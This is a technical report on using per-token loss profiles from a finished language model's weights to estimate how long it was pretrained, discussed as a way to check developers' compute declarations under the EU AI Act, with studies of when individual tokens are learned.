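# Per-token loss on pretraining-like text as evidence of how long a language model was trained

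## What a loss profile is and why a verifier would read one

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which the network predicts each token in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the network) to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on far less text and for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. Developers save checkpoints only at intervals because storing the weights after every step would cost too much, as *How Large Language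 Models Get Stuck* (2026) notes.

A language model predicts some tokens of ordinary text almost perfectly and others badly, and this pattern changes during pretraining. Someone who has only the finished weights might therefore try to use the pattern to estimate how long the model was pretrained. Governments have begun to impose legal duties based on how much computation goes into a model, and the developer's declaration is often the only record of that amount.

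### Scoring text token by token

The per-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0 for a token given probability 1, 0.69 nats at probability 0.5 and 4.6 nats at 0.01. Linguists call the same quantity surprisal and usually measure it in bits, using the base-2 logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) defines surprisal this way and equates it with a single word's contribution to the training loss, so surprisal measurements made for psycholinguistics are also measurements of per-token loss.

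This example uses the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", adapted from *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). The probabilities below are invented, for two checkpoints of the same imaginary model. The first word, "The", is not scored because no text comes before it.

| Token | Early checkpoint: probability | Loss (nats) | Late checkpoint: probability | Loss (nats) |
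|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| of | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Paris | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 2.90 | | 1.88 |

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, is 18.1 for the early checkpoint and 6.5 for the late one. A perplexity of 6.5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six or seven equally likely tokens. These averages don't show which tokens improved. The late checkpoint's total loss on the sentence is 6.1 nats lower, and "Paris" accounts for 3.8 of those nats. The loss on "of" was already low, and no amount of training will make "capital" probable after a lone "The". In a controlled task with one correct answer token per sample, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026)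 breaks a training run's smooth loss curve into many such drops on single tokens, each at its own time.

A loss profile is a list of a model's mean losses on fixed groups of tokens, so it shows differences between groups that a single average would hide. The verifier chooses the text and groups its tokens in advance, for example by difficulty, frequency, subject or date, and scores every model on the same material. Models from different developers split text into tokens differently, so comparing them requires groups of whole words, with each word's loss equal to the sum of its tokens' losses.

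Researchers have already made such profiles. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) used the Pythia models, an open family with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Each Pythia run has 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, about 300 billion tokens in all. The study computed surprisal at nine points in the run, sorted the words of its corpora into five equal groups by frequency and followed each group over time. It aimed to explain why the surprisal of larger and longer-trained models matches human reading times less well, and it chose its checkpoints accordingly. Eight of the nine fall within the first 8,000 steps and the ninth is the end of the run. The study therefore has no measurements from the 94% of training in between, where a verifier would need them to tell half a run from a whole one.

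### Training duration and computation

Training duration is the number of tokens a model processes in pretraining, counting repeats, so it can be far larger than the number of tokens in the training data. For example, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models describe an unnamed language model trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 passes, which is a training duration of about 10 trillion tokens.

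Duration and size together give the amount of computation. For a dense model, one in which every token passes through all the weights, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), P the number of parameters, meaning the individual weights, and D the training duration in tokens. The six comes from counting. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about twice as many, and two plus four is six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) introduced the estimate with P restricted to parameters outside the embedding tables, and left out terms that grow with the length of the input, which is safe when the model's internal vectors are much wider than a twelfth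 of that length. Some models send each token through only part of the network, the so-called mixture-of-experts design. For these, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts only the part in use.

Anyone with the weights can find P by adding up the sizes of the arrays in the file. They can't find D this way, because each training step changes the values of the parameters without adding any. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) trained models of 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, four at each size, with durations that spanned a factor of 16. The four models of any one size would have the same parameter count, so an inspector who only counted parameters could not tell them apart. Parameter count is also a poor guide to training computation when models differ in size. Among the Commission's examples,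 a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²³.

When a developer keeps D private, outsiders have to estimate it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models have open weights, but *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) still had to estimate their token counts by assuming the same proportions as in the previous generation. This gave 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for each of the others.

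### The limits and the declaration

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest thresholds now in force. According to the European Commission, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its provider takes on further duties, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold or expecting to meet it, and must state the estimated compute and how it was estimated, according to the trade site PPC Land. A July 2026 amendment mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

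The formula's result depends heavily on D. The largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family has 70 billion parameters, and *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) puts its training data at about 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the systemic-risk line. A file of the same shape would cross the line if its developer had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

The Commission's guidelines count more than the product of size and duration. They add the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, but exclude the compute spent on a parent model from which a developer distils a smaller one (trains it to imitate the parent's outputs). Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call that omission a loophole and want the parent counted. A perfect estimate of D from the weights would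 not show how much compute went into fine-tuning and synthetic data, or into a parent model.

The Commission asks providers for an estimate accurate to within 30%, and its AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, it may evaluate a model itself. Such an evaluation tests what the model does, so the number of training tokens still comes from the developer.

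### How verifiers propose to check a run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla*, describes a Prover, who trains the model, and a Verifier, who wants to know whether the Prover followed the rules. The Prover is willing to cheat, but only if it can still appear compliant. Under Shavit's scheme, chip firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. An inspector could then confirm, with high probability, that retraining from the transcript would produce the snapshots. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could assemble a hidden stock.

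Repeating the whole run would be expensive and would not settle the matter. Two runs from different random starting points end with different but equally valid weights (*SciCheck*, 2026), so there is no single correct answer to compare against. Short stretches of training can be reproduced, up to small rounding differences, if the developer has committed in advance to the starting weights and the order of the batches. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replays of this kind with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour, and tests the method on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

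Checks on declared training runs don't detect undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, a verifier re-runs samples of it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six partly independent layers of checking, from security features inside chips to interviews and whistleblowers, and judge that the hardware layers will probably be open to circumvention until much more research is done. Electricity meters are among the simpler instruments. On simulated power data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the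 operator did not try to hide them. The best hiding strategy they tried concealed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day their detector still caught at least 87% of the runs hidden this way.

All of these methods need access during the run or records from it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) observes that cryptographic proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) observes that models already in circulation lack the transcripts that replay requires. Shavit adds that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips when he wrote, that many of these lack the security features his scheme needs, and that governments may be unable to locate them. Evidence from finished weights would be useful for a model that predates any monitoring, a leaked copy, a run on untracked chips, or a declaration that comes with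 no transcript.

A loss profile would be weaker evidence than a replay. *OVIG* (2026) notes that methods that look only at a final model's behaviour can help to establish ownership or the use of particular data, but do not by themselves establish that a developer followed the declared process. A profile could at most be inconsistent with a declaration. Since the rules penalise large runs, the verifier would look for understated token counts, and would have to show that the model predicts text too well, in the wrong places, for the number of tokens declared. An honest developer with unusually good data might produce the same profile from fewer tokens, and a careless verifier would wrongly accuse it of understating its run.

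### Three claims

A verifier might use a loss profile as evidence for any of three claims about a set of weights: that the model received a stated amount of training, that it was trained on stated data, and that nobody altered the weights afterwards. Each claim calls for a different comparison.

To estimate how long a model was trained, a verifier compares its loss with that of reference checkpoints whose training duration is known. Ideally, these were trained with the same data mixture and filtering, architecture, optimiser and schedule as the model. Otherwise, a low loss could reflect either more training tokens or better ones.

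To check the data, the verifier compares the loss on text that the developer claims to have used with the loss on similar text that the model never saw. Other researchers use the weights instead of the loss. *WARP* (2026) estimates what share of a model's training text came from each domain, with an average error of 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2-Small, both small models by current standards. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) picks substitute fine-tuning data from a large corpus, and in some cases a model trained on the substitute comes close to the original's performance. A verifier could know the mixture and still not know how many times the developer trained the model on it.

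The claim of no later alteration is that the weights have not changed since pretraining, either through fine-tuning or through induced forgetting, which is further training meant to remove something the model had learned. Existing tools in this area mostly test a model's ancestry. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens that two models rank highest, at several depths of the network, after a fixed set of prompts, to judge whether the models share an ancestor. It does not estimate how long the ancestor was trained. Finlayson (2026) warns in a university lecture, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, that fine-tuning can erase such signatures while the capability remains, and that the comparison requires the alleged base model.

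The claim about the amount of training depends on the claim about alteration. If a short bout of extra training can raise a model's loss on the tokens it learned last, a developer can make a long run look like a short one, and a verifier who compares the model with untampered reference checkpoints will underestimate how long it was trained.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have directly tested how well a loss profile estimates training duration. Such a study would estimate models' known training token counts from their profiles, with the counts hidden, and report the errors, including those for recipes absent from the reference set. Finlayson's lecture lists as an open question whether one can infer from an open-weight model how its developer trained it.

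The closest work that uses only a model's weights is on a far smaller scale, with a handful of images rather than trillions of tokens. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, predicted how many images someone had used to fine-tune an image model, with a mean error of 0.36 images. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small add-on matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged, and the size and spectrum of those matrices varied with the number of images. The method estimates the number of distinct examples, whereas a compute limit depends on the total number processed, including repeats.

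Epoch AI uses a more similar method when it lacks the details of a training run. It fits a curve for each benchmark to models with known compute and scores, then uses the curves to estimate the compute that would produce the unknown model's scores. It checks the fits against held-out scores and advises using only reference models with similar algorithmic efficiency, which is the same recipe problem. Even the entries marked as confident in its database have a 90% interval of a factor of three either way. An estimator with that accuracy could expose a tenfold understatement but would not help with a model near the threshold, where the Commission expects the provider's own figure to be accurate to within 30%.

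Loss on ordinary text might be better evidence than benchmark scores of how long a model was trained, because pretraining directly reduces it and a verifier can measure it on millions of tokens. To judge whether it is, we have to piece together work by people who were studying how models learn, planning compute budgets, dating a model's knowledge, looking for memorised text or trying to make models forget.

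## Pretraining runs with saved checkpoints: when each token is learned

A loss profile can indicate how long a model was trained only if the loss on different tokens falls at different times and those times are similar across runs. Researchers can test both conditions by scoring the same text at every saved checkpoint of their pretraining runs.

The average loss over a text is a poor guide to what a model has learned or how long it was trained. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) measured the loss of early checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a fixed sample of the Pythia training corpus. The mean loss fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, 2.80 at step 5,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Over the same steps, the model's accuracy at choosing the right one of two names to complete a sentence dropped below chance and then recovered, while the average loss kept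 falling. The improvement also shrinks quickly, since doubling the training from 1,000 to 2,000 steps removed 0.59 nats, and doubling it from 5,000 to 10,000 removed 0.12. Step 10,000 is about 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the way through a Pythia run. A verifier therefore needs to know which tokens' losses are still changing after that point.

### One million tokens in five runs

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter English model with the GPT-2 architecture five times from scratch. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Each run took a million steps and processed about 33 billion tokens, or between six and seven passes through a dataset of 5.1 billion. The researchers saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end.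 At every checkpoint, they recorded the loss on the same million tokens, ten from each of 100,000 sequences that the models had not trained on.

To measure when a model learns a token, they fitted a curve of 25 straight pieces to the token's losses over training. They defined the token's age of acquisition as the logarithm of the training step at which this curve first gets halfway from chance to its own lowest point. Chance is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, about 15.6 bits for a 50,000-token vocabulary. If the curve's lowest point is 3.6 bits, the halfway mark is 9.6 bits. This is a lenient standard, since 9.6 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 780. A common token can reach it when the model has learned only how common each token is.

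Their measure, forgettability, is the sum of every rise in a token's fitted loss curve. A token whose loss falls to 4 bits, climbs back to 7 and then falls to 3 has a forgettability of 3 bits. Of the 269 tokens that were among both the most forgotten 5% and the best-predicted 5% at the end of training, 92% had a sudden rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits that later training reversed.

Each token's curve was similar from run to run. For the median token, the curve in a second run was closer to the same token's curve in the first run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. About 700 of the million tokens were still closer, but even individual peaks and dips tended to recur. Because each run used a different random data order, the particular batch at a given step can't explain a sudden drop that happens at the same stage in all five runs. Chang and colleagues conclude that some learning depends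 on what the model has learned before. A verifier can therefore use a single reference run in place of other runs with the same recipe. The timing of learning was less repeatable than the final losses. Across runs, final losses correlated at 0.98, ages of acquisition at 0.84 and forgettability at 0.79.

Researchers could repeat the comparison on the public checkpoints from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 runs to the Pythia family. Five of the family's model sizes now have ten runs each, with different random seeds and data orders.

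### How far frequency explains the timing

Language models learn common tokens first. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens that the five models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps (33 million training tokens), their losses most resembled those of a model that predicts only from how often each token occurs. As training continued, their losses most resembled those of simple counting models that predict from the previous token, then from the previous two, then three, then four.

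Chang and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to see which features of a token predict its curve. The token's log frequency alone explained 76% of the variance in age of acquisition, and adding five more features, including context length and part of speech, raised that only to 78%. Frequency predicted the rest of the curve much less well, explaining 27% of the variance in final loss and 8% in forgettability. For both of these, adding the token's probability given the previous four tokens explained more additional variance than frequency had.

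The 76% probably overstates the role of frequency, because the halfway mark is so low. The measure also gives misleading dates for some tokens that the models never learned. The team looked at 122 tokens that were extremely improbable given the four tokens before them but seemed to have very early ages of acquisition. For most of them, loss was lowest in the first 1,000 steps, when the model was only learning frequencies, and then rose. For 96% of them, the model never improved on chance by more than 5%. Because the model improved so little on these tokens, a verifier would be wrong to class them as learned early.

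The correlation between a word's loss and its rarity also levels off fairly early in training. After that, it can't distinguish a shorter run from a longer one, even though the losses themselves may still be falling. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) measured this correlation over 154 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and found that it settled at about 0.60. The correlation was lower in larger Pythia models.

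### Tokens that stand still

Over any limited stretch of training, the loss on most tokens changes very little. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens and measured its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. Then they fitted a straight line to each token's losses. They counted a token as falling if its line dropped by more than 0.2 from start to end, and as rising if it rose by more than 0.2. They sorted the remaining tokens into low and high by comparing each token's last loss with the average.

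Over 15 billion tokens of training, the loss stayed low on 51% of validation tokens, stayed high on 11%, fell on 26% and rose on 12%. The loss on the 62% that stayed low or high therefore gives almost no evidence of how much of that training had taken place. An earlier group of researchers took an unchanging loss as a sign that the model had already learned a token. Lin and colleagues disagree, because some tokens with an unchanging loss have a high loss and are hard to predict. Many of the tokens with unstable losses came from gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references.

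These shares come from one stage of an unusual run. The model had already finished general pretraining and was specialising in mathematics, so some of the rising losses may reflect the change of subject. A straight line also can't show when a drop happened.

To train only on useful tokens, the team ran the whole text through the network but applied the training loss only to tokens on which the model did much worse than a reference model trained on high-quality text. The loss on the skipped tokens rose significantly. The team's table lists 9 billion training tokens for the smaller model, although 15 billion passed through it. A model trained this way would have high losses on the skipped tokens, and a verifier would be wrong to read those losses as signs of a short run.

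### A sigmoid for each token

The most detailed account of how single tokens add up to a training curve is *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, from a team at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and two universities. It starts from a familiar regularity. Averaged over a large validation text, a model's loss falls along a smooth curve of the form

L(t) = k × t^(−α) + E

where t is the amount of training, k and α are constants, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Researchers call a curve like this a power law. The team considered three explanations for it. The optimisation process might impose the curve on all tokens, or each token's loss might follow a power law of its own, or different tokens might drop at different times. When they compared the same tokens across three independent runs, the drops came at similar times, which speaks against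 the first explanation. The single curves looked like steps, which speaks against the second.

They therefore described each token's loss by a sigmoid, a smooth step from one level to another:

loss(t) ≈ L_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ × (t − τ))], with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

L_after is the level at which the loss settles, and Δ is the size of the drop. The learning time τ is the point at which the loss has fallen by half of Δ. A larger sharpness λ makes the drop more abrupt, and the loss goes from 10% to 90% of the way down over an interval of about 4.4/λ.

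In the invented sentence about Paris from the previous section, the loss on the last word fell from 3.91 nats to 0.11, so Δ is 3.80. If τ is 50 billion tokens and λ is 0.2 per billion, the loss is 3.46 after 40 billion tokens, 2.01 after 50 billion and 0.56 after 60 billion. Most of the drop happens within a span of 22 billion tokens around τ, and training before or after that span barely changes the loss on this word.

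The rate at which the loss falls is the slope of the sigmoid:

slope(t) ≈ Δ × λ × σ(λ × (t − τ)) × [1 − σ(λ × (t − τ))]

This is a single hump, which the team calls a learning pulse. It peaks at the learning time with a height of Δ × λ / 4, falls to zero on both sides, and has area Δ. For "Paris", the peak rate is 0.19 nats per billion tokens.

### From single drops to the whole curve

The average loss is the mean of all the single losses, so the rate at which it falls is the mean of all the single pulses. The team simplified this sum by assuming that every token has the same pulse, g, shifted to its own learning time. Let p(τ) be the share of tokens whose learning time is τ. The rate of improvement at moment t is then

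rate(t) ≈ ∫ p(τ) × g(t − τ) dτ

This is a convolution. One places a copy of the pulse g at each learning time, scales it by the share of tokens learned then, and adds up the copies. The result depends mostly on p, the distribution of learning times, because g blurs it only slightly.

If the pulse is narrow compared with the distances over which p changes, the average loss at t falls at a rate of p(t) times the average drop per token. Summing this rate over the rest of training shows that the loss training can still remove equals the average drop times the share of tokens the model has not yet learned. If the average loss follows a power law, the share of unlearned tokens therefore shrinks as a power law too, so the model learns many tokens early and fewer in each later billion tokens of training.

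In the main test, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code, and scored a fixed validation set throughout training. They sorted tokens into 40 bins by learning time and found that the average pulse was similar across bins. The measured distribution of learning times was close to a power law, and combining it with the shared pulse reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. Pulses for different kinds of text also matched in shape. Median drops ranged from 0.79 for English factual text to 0.86 for code, which also had the sharpest drops.

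Some of this agreement comes from the procedure. Fitting several parameters to each token will produce an average that resembles the true average even if sigmoids are the wrong model. Lining up noisy curves at the middle of their largest fitted drop will produce a drop in the middle however the tokens were actually learned. The results on synthetic data are less affected by this problem. The team generated arithmetic problems with one to ten operations, whose answers are remainders after division by 23, and trained a model only on the answers. Guessing gives a loss of about 3.1 nats, and a model that has learned the rule gets a loss near zero, so each drop is easy to see. The model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell in nearly a straight line, without the power law found in ordinary text. The shape of the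 training curve depended on the mix of difficulties in the data, as the account predicts.

### Longer runs, more data, larger models

A verifier examines a finished model, not a checkpoint from partway through training. Developers normally lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further. The 300-billion-token run had no such final phase, so its checkpoints may differ from finished models trained for the same number of tokens.

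The team's experiment on the amount of data comes closer to what a verifier would compare. They trained 50 models of 290 million parameters on budgets from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens, each with a full schedule ending in learning-rate decay, and searched for good settings at each budget. They then defined a token's learning time as the budget at which finished models start to predict it well. Sigmoids, a heavy-tailed spread of learning times and a shared pulse again described the results. This result is more encouraging for a loss profile, because it means that finished models trained on different numbers of tokens have learned different sets of tokens. However, the range of budgets is narrow. The largest is 35 times the smallest and only a ninth of the tokens in the longer run.

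The team also fixed the budget at 10 billion tokens and varied model size, using 60 variants from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters. The same description fitted when the axis was computation per token. After the same amount of training, larger models had learned tokens that smaller ones had not, so a verifier has to compare models of similar size or correct for the difference. Across all three axes, the team ran more than 110 models, which took 1,178 days of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The computing time required is one reason such measurements are rare.

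### Which tokens come late

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* sorted its validation tokens in three ways and compared mean learning times.

The model learned books, papers and general web text first, then mathematics and factual text, and finally question answering, explicit reasoning and code, with code having the latest mean learning time. It learned Chinese tokens slightly later than English ones, which the team suggests may be due to how the tokenizer splits Chinese or to the balance of the corpus. As in the five small runs, it learned rare tokens much later than common ones, with only small fluctuations in between.

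The comparison by context length was the most informative about why some tokens are learned late. For each token, the Xiaohongshu team found the shortest stretch of preceding text with which the model predicts it 90% as well as with the full context. Tokens that needed only a few preceding words were learned early, and the mean learning time rose steadily up to tokens that needed more than 256. Chang and colleagues had found an effect in the same direction, but in their regression it added only 0.1 percentage points to the explained variance. They counted how much text came before the token, in sequences of at most 128 tokens, whereas the Xiaohongshu team measured how much of the text the prediction required.

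The team argues that a token becomes predictable only once the model has learned every regularity it depends on, so its learning time is about that of the last one. To predict "Paris" at the end of the example sentence, a model needs English grammar and a fact about France, and the fact takes longer to learn. The team also sketches why the spread should be a power law. Language has a few simple regularities that are reused constantly and many compound ones that are each seldom reused. If each added level of complexity multiplies the number of regularities by one constant and divides how often each is used by another, the number of regularities falls off as a power of their frequency. The argument is plausible, but the team did not measure the levels.

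When a token is learned depends on the data mixture as well as the text. The team measured the learning times of a billion candidate tokens with a 290-million-parameter model. They then resumed its training with extra weight on documents full of tokens that the model was due to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss fell 11% faster. On the arithmetic task, where they could select data more precisely, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, with the larger gains later in training. The pulses kept the same height but happened earlier. An honest developer who selects data this way could therefore end up with the loss profile of a longer run. Changing the mixture affects the broad order of learning less than the learning times, as the next section describes.

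### Reading a duration from three groups

If a model learns different groups of tokens at different times, its loss profile should depend on how long it was trained. Loss should be flat on groups it learned long ago, change with every additional billion training tokens on groups it is learning now, and not yet have started to change on groups it will learn later.

Take three invented groups with a drop of 2 nats each and a sharpness of 0.05 per billion tokens. They differ in their learning times (10, 200 and 1,000 billion tokens) and in the level at which their loss settles (0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 nats). The sigmoid formula gives these losses at three reference checkpoints:

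| Group | Learning time (billion tokens) | Loss at 100 billion | Loss at 200 billion | Loss at 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 10 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Specialist terms | 200 | 2.99 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Code with distant references | 1,000 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Average | | 2.34 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

Suppose a verifier tests an unknown model and finds losses of 0.50, 1.62 and 3.50. Only the specialist terms are informative. Their loss is 0.62 above the settled level, which is 31% of the drop, so σ is 0.69. Solving for t gives 216 billion tokens. If the measured loss on that group is off by 0.1 nats, the estimate moves only to about 211 or 221 billion.

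The same error matters far more between about 260 billion and 940 billion tokens. The specialist terms are within 0.1 nats of their settled level from the start of that range, and the code group doesn't fall by 0.1 nats until the end of it. A verifier with that measurement error can't distinguish durations within the range, so a developer could more than triple the run without the verifier detecting it. Using many groups with closely spaced learning times would fix this. A power-law spread supplies such groups, but they become increasingly sparse towards the end of training, so the late groups need a lot of text to collect enough tokens.

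In real groups of tokens, defined by subject or frequency, the tokens are learned at different times, so the group's average loss falls over a much longer part of training than a single token's loss does. This shortens the periods when the loss changes too little to indicate training duration, but it also means that a given error in the loss produces a larger error in the estimated duration.

Comparing the groups can also show that a model doesn't fit the reference scale. A model with losses of 0.50, 2.99 and 2.51 has the same average as the checkpoint at 200 billion tokens, so a verifier who looked only at the average would report 200 billion tokens. But its loss on code has fallen by a nat while its loss on specialist terms hasn't moved, which happens at no point in the reference run. This shows that the developer used a different recipe, probably with much more code, and the verifier would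 have to find a better reference run before giving any figure.

### Noise, rising losses and short runs

Loss on single tokens is much less regular than the formula suggests. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR paper, trained models of the open OLMo-2 design on several token budgets and recorded the loss on each validation token. The curves varied widely, were often noisy and had no obvious shape in common, though power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The smooth overall curve appeared only after averaging over enough tokens. The good power-law fits contradict the Xiaohongshu team's claim that single tokens don't follow power laws. In both studies, however, the average over a large set of tokens is regular, which is all a profile needs, provided that each group is large.

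A different theory of the power law would weaken the case for estimating training duration from groups of tokens. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the power law can arise from the way a language model turns its outputs into probabilities and from the training loss, without any special spread of difficulty in the data. As a model learns to put nearly all its probability on one token, its progress slows and the loss shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/3). The paper supports this with small artificial models and tests on language models. Under such a law, doubling the training removes about a fifth of the remaining loss, and the loss on early-learned tokens would never quite flatten. If most tokens behaved like this, all groups would move together, and a profile would add little information to the average loss. Repeatable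 differences in timing between kinds of text suggest this can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes late in a long run, when a verifier would most need to know.

The loss on some tokens rises during training. The Xiaohongshu team allowed for this by including tokens whose sigmoid goes up in their fits. But a fit with one step can't describe a token that the model learns, forgets and learns again, as happened with the most forgettable tokens in the five small runs. Chang and colleagues point out that a higher loss on the token that came next need not mean a worse model, because the model's probabilities may now match the language as a whole better. A rising loss in one group is ambiguous evidence of tampering, since ordinary pretraining can also cause it.

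A fit also gives no information about a token whose loss hasn't dropped yet. A model that will learn the token in the next trillion training tokens and a model that never will have the same flat, high loss on it. Chang and colleagues note that larger models learn some examples, usually late in pretraining, that smaller ones never do. Small runs therefore can't show the late part of the learning order, which is the part a verifier needs.

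The runs are small by current standards. By the formula in the previous section, training 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 37 times less than the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model and some 3,700 times less than its threshold for systemic risk. Open models of similar size have been trained on far more tokens. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) gives 4 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model and 11 trillion for the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. Intermediate checkpoints are still rare, but some are available for both families, although SmolLM2's start comparatively late. Measuring the loss on one fixed set of tokens at those checkpoints would show whether learning times continue to spread out as a power law beyond 300 billion tokens, or whether too few tokens remain to be learned.

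## Comparing models of different size, architecture and data

Checkpoints from one training run can help estimate how long another model of the same size and recipe was trained. But a verifier will usually have to examine a model of a different size that another developer trained on other text. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same average loss as a large model trained for a short time. If the two models also have the same loss on every group of tokens, the per-group losses only show how good the models are overall and don't improve the estimate of training duration.

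### Equal perplexity, similar predictions

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using 18 to 36 checkpoints for each. The models had the same tokenizer and similar training procedures, and each processed the same 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique.

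The team scored 102,350 tokens from a collection of old books at every checkpoint and grouped them by how their perplexity changed. A token's perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave it. For each token, they divided its perplexity at every later checkpoint by its perplexity at a chosen starting checkpoint and fitted a straight line to the results. They called a token rising or falling if the line had a statistically significant upward or downward slope. They called it stagnating if the slope was not significant and its first and last perplexities were both within 5% of its average perplexity.

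As training went on, the share of stagnating tokens, whose perplexity had stopped changing, grew. Most were prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks. Tokens that stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training had also stagnated in larger models, while the perplexity of tokens that had stagnated in the largest model was still falling in smaller ones. Some tokens whose perplexity kept rising in the 1.3-billion-parameter model had perplexity that rose and then fell in larger models. The team looked for a feature shared by the rising tokens, such as part of speech or position in the text, and found none.

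When Xia and colleagues plotted each group's perplexity against the model's perplexity on the whole validation set, the curves for the six sizes largely overlapped. A small model and a large model with the same overall perplexity therefore had similar perplexities on each group, even though they had used very different amounts of compute. Models with the same overall perplexity also had similar accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, and overall perplexity predicted that accuracy better than compute or training duration did. At equal compute, the smaller models were more accurate than the larger ones, except for the smallest model. After equal numbers of training tokens, the larger models were more accurate.

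A model's average loss depends on its size, training duration and recipe. A verifier can find the size by counting parameters, but not the other two. If the whole loss profile follows from the average loss, it amounts to a single measurement, which can't determine both the duration and the recipe.

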